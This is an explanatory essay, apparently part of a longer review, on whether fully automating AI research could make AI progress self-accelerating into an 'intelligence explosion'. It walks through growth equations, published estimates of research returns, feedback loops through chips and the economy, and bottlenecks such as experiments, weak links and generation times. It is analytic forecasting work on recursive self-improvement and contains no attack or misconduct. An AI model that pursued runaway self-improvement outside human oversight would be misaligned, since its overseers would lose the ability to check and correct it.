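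AI can't replenish the supply of easy discoveries. If finding the next particle requires a larger collider, even a physicist who has mastered all existing knowledge has to wait for it to be built. AI may find a cheaper design or a different experiment, but fishing out could still raise the effort needed for each advance. How much AI speeds up research therefore depends on how much of the past difficulty came from the limits of human minds rather than from fishing out, and existing estimates of β don't separate the two.

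### Why estimates for software are so uncertain

For an AI that improves AI, the β for software matters more than the β for the whole economy. Erdil and colleagues estimate the software β for several kinds of program. Here A is efficiency, so a program that does the same job with half the computing power counts as twice as efficient.

Erdil and colleagues' best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared network and record the results, which provided 255 measurements of the program's strength between 2013 and 2024, along with the number of tests run each day. They estimate β at 0.48 and λ at 0.39, so the ratio λ/β is about 0.8. This means a 1 per cent rise in testing effort brings more than three times the improvement that a 1 per cent rise in research brings in the American productivity data. The evidence that effort matters is also stronger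 than it is for the economy, though still modest.

Stockfish also shows how far a simple calculation can go wrong. Its efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, and dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 2.4, three times the more careful estimate. This calculation works only if both have been growing steadily for long enough, but testing fluctuated, and the program improved suddenly in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

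For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had little more than an average rate of improvement and a count of people who had published on the subject. Fitting the equation requires at least four measurements of A, so they had to start from broad assumptions about plausible values and adjust them to fit the data:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | β (90% range) | λ/β (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
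| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.0 (0.2–4.1) | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.0 (0.2–3.9) | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| Logic-problem solvers | 2 years | 0.6 (0.1–2.9) | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.3 (0.3–5.0) | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

(Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and linear programming finds the best way to allocate limited resources.)

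The central estimates of λ/β are all several times higher than for the American economy, which suggests that research effort has brought larger percentage gains in software than elsewhere. But the ranges are wide, and they depend on the equation and the measurements being right. The two-year doubling time for logic-problem solvers, for example, comes from combining Moore's law with another paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

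Efficiency isn't really a single number either. A new algorithm may save far more computing power on large problems than on small ones, or improve results on one benchmark and hardly affect another. To measure research input, researchers have to decide whether progress in chess programs depends on the few people who write the leading ones or on everyone who works on game-playing software. The smaller group usually grows much faster in a young field, so counting only that group makes research look less productive.

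Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because people often move into a field when it is already advancing quickly. The counts of authors leave out the computing power used for experiments. If computing power grew faster than the number of authors, some of the progress credited to people came from the extra computing power.

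## When AI research becomes self-accelerating

In the equation for producing ideas, dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β), research effort L is set outside the equation, because better technology doesn't by itself supply more researchers. AI software could be an exception. Once AI systems do the research, better software lets the same computers do more of it. AI progress then speeds up by itself if their research effort grows fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of each further improvement.

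### Software that supplies its own researchers

Suppose AI can do every task in software research, and let A be the efficiency of the software. A company with computing power K can run K × A automated researchers, since software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many on the same chips. Putting K × A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ × (K × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With K fixed, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. With a fixed number of human researchers, p = 1 − β, so progress cannot accelerate if β is above 0. Automated researchers add λ to the exponent, so progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With the values Erdil and colleagues found for the chess program Stockfish (λ = 0.39, β = 0.48), each doubling would take about 6 per cent longer than the last.

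*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) derives this condition and estimates how large the automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of a factor of ten either way, but even 2 million would be far more than the thousands of people that the leading companies employ. A workforce of that size would speed up progress as soon as it started work, whatever the values of λ and β, but those values determine whether the pace would then keep rising.

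*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the two outcomes with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same computers can therefore run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows, although every generation builds a better successor. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, and each later one also takes 50 per cent more than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers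 as the one before, which keeps the doubling time constant.

This makes Chalmers's objection to Good more precise. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow holds only if the work required for each doubling grows more slowly than the capacity to do it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that even full automation of AI research may not lead to acceleration if returns diminish steeply or another input runs short.

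### What the estimates can and can't tell

Most forecasts use the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research. r is the number of times software doubles when the total research on it doubles, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues take their values from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent range is entirely above 1 for only one field.

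Across the three fields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months.

The 17-month estimate is less reliable than the claim that progress would accelerate. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd if researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. If λ is instead 0.5 and the ratio of λ to β is unchanged, β is 0.36, each doubling takes 91 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes nearly four years. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates. How sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which the data constrain much less tightly than the ratio.

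Chan and colleagues list several other reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. As with other software, growing computing power may account for some of the progress credited to researchers. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. If growing computing power did contribute, r would be lower with computing power fixed than the historical record suggests. However, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and counting these would raise r.

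The studies also measure A by how little compute developers need to train a system to a given level, whereas the number of researchers a company can run depends on how little compute its software uses when running. More efficient training yields a more capable system from the same compute, and somebody has to decide how many extra researchers that is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, and admit that this is questionable. The assumption could easily understate the increase, since perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius.

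### Eth and Davidson's range

Forethought starts from the estimates of r for particular kinds of software and gives most weight to the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition. It also makes a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. Efficiency on large problems improved by 28 per cent a year for the median type of algorithm, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which would make r about 4. Eth and Davidson advise treating this estimate especially cautiously.

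Eth and Davidson then adjust r for gains that efficiency doesn't measure. Improvements after training and entirely new abilities could each raise r by up to a factor of two, which gives a range of about 1 to 4. But researchers have had more computing power for experiments every year, and they might find fewer improvements if it stopped growing. Allowing for that lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2. They conclude that accelerating progress from software alone is "at least decently likely".

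Even the lower part of this range allows rapid change. Suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month and that researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1). At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but the software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. At r = 3, the doublings after the first take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. The software therefore improves 32-fold in about 73 days, compared with about fourfold over the same period at r = 0.7.

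### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate how likely different outcomes are. Their scenario begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays constant, and nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe. They ran many simulations with different values for three main inputs: how much progress speeds up at the start, the value of r, and how far software can improve.

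Their central value for r is 1.2. They reach it through a chain of adjustments:

| What they take into account | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Past gains in the efficiency of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also produces more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Developers make further improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
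| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns decline by 2030 as software uses up its room for improvement | 1.2 |

The result depends heavily on individual steps. The second row doubles r based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, which suggested multiplying by 1.7 and 2.5 respectively. Without that step, the same later adjustments would leave r at about 0.6, and progress would slow down. The fifth row compares two estimates of how quickly image recognition improved, with doubling times of 16 and 9 months. They come from different groups using different methods, so part of the gap may be unrelated to the size of computers. Without the fifth row's step, r would be about 2.1.

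Davidson and Houlden deal with this by letting r vary between 0.4 and 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. They give a probability of about 60 per cent that progress will accelerate after the initial jump. That figure is the share of the logarithmic range that lies above 1, so it restates their judgement about r and is not additional evidence for it.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the initial speed-up from surveys and a simple calculation. Five AI researchers guessed that such a workforce would speed up AI progress by between 2 and 20 times, averaging about 5. Since Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to computing power, a fivefold speed-up overall would mean a tenfold speed-up in software. In the calculation, they treat experiments as a separate input and assume that progress rises with the square root of the amount of thinking. Thinking 30 times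 as fast then makes progress 5.5 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by only 2.8, because they partly duplicate one another's work. Together, these changes produce 900 times as much thinking and a 15-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

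The simulations gave these probabilities:

| Amount of AI progress, at the recent pace | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

GPT-2 mostly produced rambling text. The first version of ChatGPT came three years later, and o3, which reasons through problems step by step, followed after another three years.

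Acceleration contributes little to the central forecast. Three years of overall progress is six years of software progress, and software improving at a constant eight times its previous pace would make that much progress within a year. With Davidson and Houlden's central values, each doubling at first takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. Because r falls as software approaches its limits, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of the possible doublings, when the pace is still less than 20 per cent above its starting level. In the growth equation, c jumps and p is barely above 1. Ten years of progress in one would usually need much more acceleration, and so a higher r that stays high for longer.

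The weakest input is probably the estimate of how far software can improve before reaching its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's learning up to adulthood takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ calculations, and assume that developers will train the first system of this kind with 10²⁸. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then be a 10,000-fold improvement. They expect that AI could go well beyond this, because people learn from relatively little data and spend much of their time on things irrelevant to AI research. Their final range is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, so the upper end is ten billion times the lower. They say it involves "a fair amount of guesswork" and put little faith in the exact probabilities.

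### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume far more growth than the evidence supports. The hypothesis is that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for this. Intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to rise a thousandfold. Advocates usually have much faster growth in mind. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad considers such claims extraordinary, meaning improbable before considering the evidence, and concludes that they need correspondingly strong support. Advocates would have to show that growth will keep accelerating through many more doublings,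 not just that it is accelerating now. Rapid growth often levels off, as world population growth did.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The most relevant to the condition λ > β is that good ideas become harder to find. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad sees no sign that AI will be an exception, and gives the example of Moore's law, which took an 18-fold rise in research effort to sustain.

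In the equation, research can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, provided that the number of researchers grows quickly enough to compensate. Moore's law supports the case for acceleration. While the research effort needed rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip rose more than a millionfold. If chips had done their own research, with a workforce proportional to their transistors, they would have had far more researchers than they needed. Using Bloom and colleagues' values (β = 0.2, with λ set at 1), each doubling would have taken only 57 per cent as long as the last. Research productivity has fallen much more steeply in drug discovery, but a new drug doesn't enlarge the workforce that looks for the next one, so this is weak evidence about a technology that adds to its own research workforce.

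The point about sustained growth is harder to answer. Nobody has shown that r for AI software would stay above 1 over many orders of magnitude, and in Davidson and Houlden's central case it doesn't. They forecast much less growth than the claim Thorstad disputes, though it would still be an enormous change for one year. The demand for extraordinary evidence seems right for Bostrom's curve, but it is less convincing for the modest claim that progress would accelerate at first. That claim requires λ to be larger than β. Both are uncertain and the estimates put them fairly close together, which doesn't justify starting from a very low probability that λ is larger.

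### Loops through chips and the economy

So far K has been fixed, but AI could also design better chips, help build more of them, and raise the output that pays for them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider three feedback loops in a rough research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* They put the chance that better software alone would be enough to sustain acceleration at about 50 per cent. For better chip designs they say 65 per cent, and for robots that build chip factories and more robots, 80 per cent. These figures leave out regulation and anything else people might do to slow AI down.

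For chip design, Davidson and colleagues start from a historical r of about 5. They lower it to 3 because they assume that thinking makes up about 60 per cent of the inputs to chip research, then double it to 6 because better chips can both run more AI systems and train more capable ones. They settle on about 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made, and accept that r may be lower still if chips are close to their physical limits. For robots, r is at least about 1 unless raw materials become scarce, because twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones. Any improvement in the robots raises r further.

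When several loops operate together, their r values add up. Software with an r of 0.7 would fizzle out by itself, but together with chip research at 0.5 it would accelerate. Davidson and colleagues therefore raise the probability to about 75 per cent for software and chip design combined, and to 90 per cent for all three loops. The increase is modest because the same facts could weaken every loop, for example if extra intelligence did little to help research.

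The growth model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, which Davidson and colleagues built with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, makes this rule precise and extends it to partial automation. Each activity has a loop strength, which is the percentage gain it eventually produces when the AI workforce doing it grows by 1 per cent. The strengths are about 1 for producing goods, 1 for software research, 5 for chip research and 0.5 for research in the rest of the economy. If AI does only part of the work, the strength shrinks in proportion. Growth becomes superexponential when:

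(automated share of production × 1) + (of software research × 1) + (of chip research × 5) + (of general research × 0.5) > 1

To see why the terms add up, imagine that the number of effective AI workers rises by 1 per cent, and that they do all the work everywhere. Software becomes 1 per cent more efficient, so the same chips run 1 per cent more workers. Chips become 5 per cent better, which adds another 5 per cent. Output rises by 1 per cent because of the extra labour and by 0.5 per cent because of better general technology, and it pays for 1.5 per cent more chips. The original 1 per cent has led to a further 7.5 per cent. To keep growth from slowing down, it only had to lead to another 1 per cent, and much less automation can do that:

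| What AI automates | Sum of the loops |
|---|---|
| Half of production and half of general research | 0.75 |
| All software research and nothing else | 1 |
| 20% of chip research and nothing else | 1 |
| 17% of software research and of chip research | about 1 |
| 13% of everything | about 1 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.33 |

Fully automating software research brings the sum to exactly 1, which gives steady exponential growth. A small contribution from anywhere else pushes the sum above 1, so growth accelerates. Growth can also accelerate without full automation if AI does enough of the work in chip research.

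Most of these thresholds depend on the strength of 5 for chips, which the history of Moore's law implies if λ is 1. If λ were 0.5 and β stayed at 0.2, the strength would be 2.5, and AI would have to do 40 per cent of chip research, or 20 per cent of everything. The condition also leaves out how long each loop takes. A company can use better software almost at once, but it can't get better chips until factories are ready to make them, so acceleration through chips alone could still be quite slow.

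In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5 per cent of everything else. Growth reaches a singularity within six years of the point at which AI can do all software research, but the simulation doesn't predict when that point will come. It has no ceiling on technology, since nothing could reach infinity with one, and it assumes that the returns to research stay as good as they have been. Davidson and Houlden drop that assumption for software, and r then falls below 1 fairly early. The loops through chips and production would have to make up the difference, and the sum of 1.33 allows software's share to fall by only a third. Tasks that AI can't do might hold back the rest, but Davidson and colleagues find that growth still becomes explosive if automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

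### A rule for any set of loops

Cunningham and colleagues generalise this approach. They draw a diagram with arrows from each input to whatever it helps to produce, and give each arrow an elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1 per cent. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to find its strength, then add up the strengths and compare the total with 1.

In the simplest version, better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps to find it. Suppose that making algorithms 1 per cent more efficient directly raises the flow of improvements by 0.4 per cent, which means that β is 0.6. Suppose it also makes AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and that each 1 per cent gain in capability raises the flow by 0.5 per cent. The effect through capability is then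 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the total effect is 0.8. Because the total is below 1, progress slows down unless people add more researchers or computing power. If AI became more useful in research and the 0.5 rose to 0.9, the total would be 1.12 and progress would accelerate. The condition λ > β is a special case. With full automation and a workforce proportional to A, the direct effect is 1 − β and the effect through capability is λ, so the total exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

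This version only requires measuring how strongly each quantity responds to the others at a given time. Nobody needs to know how humans, AI systems and experiments combine to produce discoveries, or whether AI can do every task. But the responses can change, so passing the threshold doesn't guarantee that acceleration will continue. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of its own development more than others. If training involves two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them need a hundred times less, the total falls by only 49.5 per cent, and further progress on that step barely reduces it. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double that share.

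Progress might also accelerate only in a narrow set of abilities. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, which computers can test quickly and cheaply. Other abilities may depend on data that are slow to collect, and could advance at an ordinary pace while algorithms improve much faster. Faster progress inside an AI company might then have little effect on the wider economy.

Once AI also earns money that pays for computing power and data, several quantities grow together. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress then accelerates if the contributions of the separate feedback loops add up to more than 1. In the example above, diminishing returns take away 0.6 and the loop through capability gives back 0.4, so that loop contributes 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67. Revenue adds two more loops. The first runs through training data and computing power. If 1 per cent more capability raises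 revenue by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more data and computing power raises capability by 0.4 per cent, this loop contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The second runs through experiments and AI researchers, which revenue also pays for. If 1 per cent more of both raises the flow of improvements by 0.3 per cent, this loop contributes another 0.2. The total is 1.07, so progress accelerates even though none of the three loops could sustain it alone.

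These elasticities are invented, but the feedback loops through money already exist. A single AI company can buy more chips as its revenue grows, without any visible change in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues still expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the loop through algorithms.

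## What limits the speed of the feedback loop

Even a feedback loop strong enough to accelerate can run short of inputs. AI systems that think fast may still have to wait for experiments, factories or people, and every round of improvement takes some time. Software may also eventually have little left to improve. Some of these limits would stop progress from speeding up, while others would only delay it or cap how far it goes.

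### When thinking outruns experiments

Suppose a research project needs six months of thinking and then six months of experiments. If AI does the thinking instantly, the project still takes six months, so research is at most twice as fast.

Economists describe such bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Let T be the amount of thinking and E the amount of experiments, both starting at 1. If they have equal weight, research effort R is:

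R = [½ × T^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5, both (σ−1)/σ and σ/(σ−1) equal −1, so the formula becomes:

R = 1 / (½/T + ½/E)

With experiments fixed at E = 1, ten times as much thinking raises R to 1.8. As T grows without limit, ½/T shrinks to nothing and R approaches 1/½ = 2, the same result as in the six-month example. The outcome depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Research effort with 100 times as much thinking | With unlimited thinking |
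|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of experiments stops acceleration. Research effort reaches a ceiling beyond which more AI researchers don't help, and progress slows if β is above 0. When σ is 1, progress can accelerate, but with equal weights λ has to be more than twice β. When σ is above 1, progress can accelerate if λ > β, the same condition as without the bottleneck.

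Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive these conditions and try to estimate σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek did between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If companies can easily substitute computing power for researchers, they should have responded by buying much more of it per researcher. They did, and the estimate of σ is 2.58, which means extra thinking could largely make up for a fixed supply of computers.

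But the leading models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of the largest model needed more and more computing power. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using the number of these large experiments a company can run as the input, and got a σ of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

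The estimates disagree because the price of computing power fell while the price of a large experiment rose faster than wages. Whether the input is computing power or large experiments, companies spent a growing share of their money on it and a shrinking share on wages. Spending a larger share on computing power as it got cheaper suggests that it can replace researchers, whereas spending a larger share on large experiments as they got more expensive suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

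The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. The second estimate therefore holds the number of large experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs it is meant to compare.

The speed of the feedback loop depends heavily on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. If a company can learn the same thing from an experiment a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many on the same computers. If AI systems kept getting better at learning from small experiments, companies could keep running more of them, and computing power would limit progress less.

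### Improvements that only pay off at scale

Some algorithms give little sign of their value in small experiments. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of these gains by training small models with and without particular improvements. Most less than doubled efficiency, and all the improvements tested raised it about eightfold together. Adding other researchers' estimates for improvements the team hadn't tested still left the total below a hundredfold.

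The missing gains seem to come from changes that save more computing power in larger training runs. The most important was the switch to the transformer from an older design, the LSTM. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the switch reduced the computing power needed by a factor of about 350. The switch and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data together accounted for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

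If this is right, much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of discoveries came from two discoveries whose benefit grew as developers bought more computing power. That benefit would stop growing if computing power did. Researchers might also miss the next such discovery, because it could look useless or even harmful in a small test.

Fixed computing power would therefore weaken the software feedback loop, and could stop acceleration if λ is only slightly larger than β. But the leading companies already have very large computers, so a new design as good as the transformer could bring a large gain immediately. The extrapolation is also long, starting from models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). And some large gains evidently don't need ever larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress since 2019 has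 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700.

### Weak links in the economy

The same arithmetic applies to the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantities while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of total spending, output is multiplied by:

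(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy, so with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5, an unlimited supply of it would raise output by only about 2 per cent. If cognitive work makes up a third of the economy, as the paper estimates, an unlimited supply of all cognitive work would raise output by 50 per cent. At σ = 0.3, the value used in the paper's simulations, it would raise output by just under 20 per cent.

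The tasks that still need people are weak links, because they limit total output however cheap everything else becomes. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws on the essay to support the forecast in its title.

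Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy where automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. In one version, machines keep improving as fast as they have across American business since 1950. Growth speeds up, but so slowly that by 2060 incomes are only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060.

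If people always have to do 3 per cent of the tasks, growth in both versions eventually falls towards 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. Weak links therefore delay acceleration if machines can eventually take over every essential task, and end it if they can't. Both versions base the pace of automation on earlier machines, so they provide little evidence about how quickly AI will take over tasks.

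Erdil and Besiroglu point out that even an economy with permanent weak links could grow a great deal before those links limit its growth. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited automation of 95 per cent of the economy multiplies output by 20 if σ = 0.5, and by between three and four if σ = 0.3.

### Removing bottlenecks fast enough

The analysis so far assumes that AI can do a fixed share of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research in which this share keeps rising. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI can do half of the tasks in unlimited quantities. Research effort can then rise to at most four times its original level, rather than twice, because the people who used to do those tasks move to the other half. When only a quarter of the tasks need people, the limit is 16 times the original level. Each halving of the human share multiplies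 the limit by four, so progress can keep accelerating even though AI never takes over the last task.

The human share has to shrink quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Tadepalli estimates how quickly the share is shrinking by using time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needed people. With Tadepalli's central values, the human share has to fall by about 28 per cent a year, and better software alone cuts it by about 69 per cent.

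However, AI systems also have to become more efficient as they take over more tasks, because if the number of chips is fixed, each kind of work gets less computing power. The margin here is much narrower. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers working on it has grown about 2.4-fold, so automated researchers would multiply only slightly faster than needed to sustain that growth.

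When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability, since it depends on which ranges seemed plausible. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80 per cent of the simulations. The rate at which efficiency improves accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than any other factor.

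This is a good answer to the claim that a few human tasks must stop the loop, but it doesn't address the concern about experiments, because Tadepalli's model includes only the computing power that runs AI researchers. Automation lets people move to other tasks, but it doesn't free up computers that are already busy with experiments.

### The length of each round

In the growth equation, an improvement speeds up research as soon as somebody makes it. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such round the "generation time".

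An example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 shows why it matters. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research that makes this possible. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After each round, the time left before the four-year mark equals the length of the round that just ended. Infinitely many rounds therefore fit within four years, and the speed of computers becomes infinite.

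In Solomonoff's version, computers become infinitely fast after four years, which requires the rounds to become arbitrarily short. If no round can take less than three months, the first four rounds still last 3.75 years and make computers 16 times as fast. After that, their speed doubles every three months, so after five years they are 512 times as fast as at the start.

If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before a given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so there can be no singularity, however large the gains. Growth can still be superexponential. If an AI system improves by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third and so on, its growth rate keeps rising, and after a year it is about 310 times as capable.

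Ord proves that a singularity requires two conditions, and exceeding one can't make up for failing the other. The rounds must get shorter quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition. The gains must also add up without limit, which is the boundlessness condition.

For example, rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … years become arbitrarily short but still fail the Zeno condition, because their total length grows without limit. The first 83 rounds take five years, and the first 12,367 take ten. No singularity occurs, even if every round brings an enormous gain. Rounds of 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 … years satisfy the condition, because together they take only about 1.64 years. A singularity then occurs even if the gains shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ …, since these gains add up without limit.

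Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system may be able to redesign its scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of the system, so these improvements would probably run out quickly unless the model itself got better. Designing a better way to train the model takes months.

If each round improves AI by the same percentage, Ord expects progress to go through four phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over more of their work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, progress levels off as AI approaches some upper limit.

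Measurements over a limited period can't show which path AI is on, because the outcome depends on how short the rounds can eventually get. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times.

Whether growth looks superexponential also depends on the measure, since a quantity can grow superexponentially while its logarithm does not. Evidence of a singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system fails at one task in 10, and later versions fail at one in 20 and one in 40. The average number of tasks between failures doubles each time, while the success rate rises from 90 to 95 and then 97.5 per cent. If the system stopped failing altogether, the number of tasks between failures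 would be infinite and the success rate would be 100 per cent.

Ord points out that METR's time horizon could become infinite for ordinary computer work while AI systems were still worse than people at learning from a few examples or coming up with original ideas. This is a reason to be cautious about Tadepalli's estimate of how quickly AI is taking over research, because the remaining work may be hard for reasons other than how long it takes.

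### Factories, laboratories and trials

Rounds that involve the physical world are the hardest to shorten. Ord expects a successor to the most advanced machines for printing chips to take decades to develop. Other physical steps take less time but are still slow compared with software. Rough figures for ordinary projects are:

| Step | Usual time | What is hard to speed up |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment on living cells | days to weeks | The cells have to grow |
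| A large data centre | 1–3 years | Construction and the supply of electricity |
| A chip factory | 2–5 years | Construction, then installing and adjusting the machines |
| Clinical trials of a new drug | 6–8 years | Recruiting patients and waiting for effects to appear |

AI could shorten some of these delays by planning better, avoiding failed experiments or running simulations instead of experiments. Caution and the way people organise the work also add time. In 2020, companies took Covid-19 vaccines from the first human trials to authorisation in less than a year, partly by overlapping stages that normally follow one another. But a trial that measures whether patients are still healthy after five years must take at least five years.

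Physical delays mostly postpone acceleration. A company can build ten factories at the same time, and if better AI makes each new generation of factories more productive than the last by a growing margin, growth can keep speeding up despite the time construction takes.

How much these delays slow research in general again depends on σ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research effort as a combination of thinking with physical labour and equipment, and gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because wages make up about 70 per cent of research spending. It assumes that σ is 1, so a hundredfold increase in thinking makes research effort about 25 times as large. With the same weight and σ at 0.5, even unlimited thinking would make research effort only 3.3 times as large.

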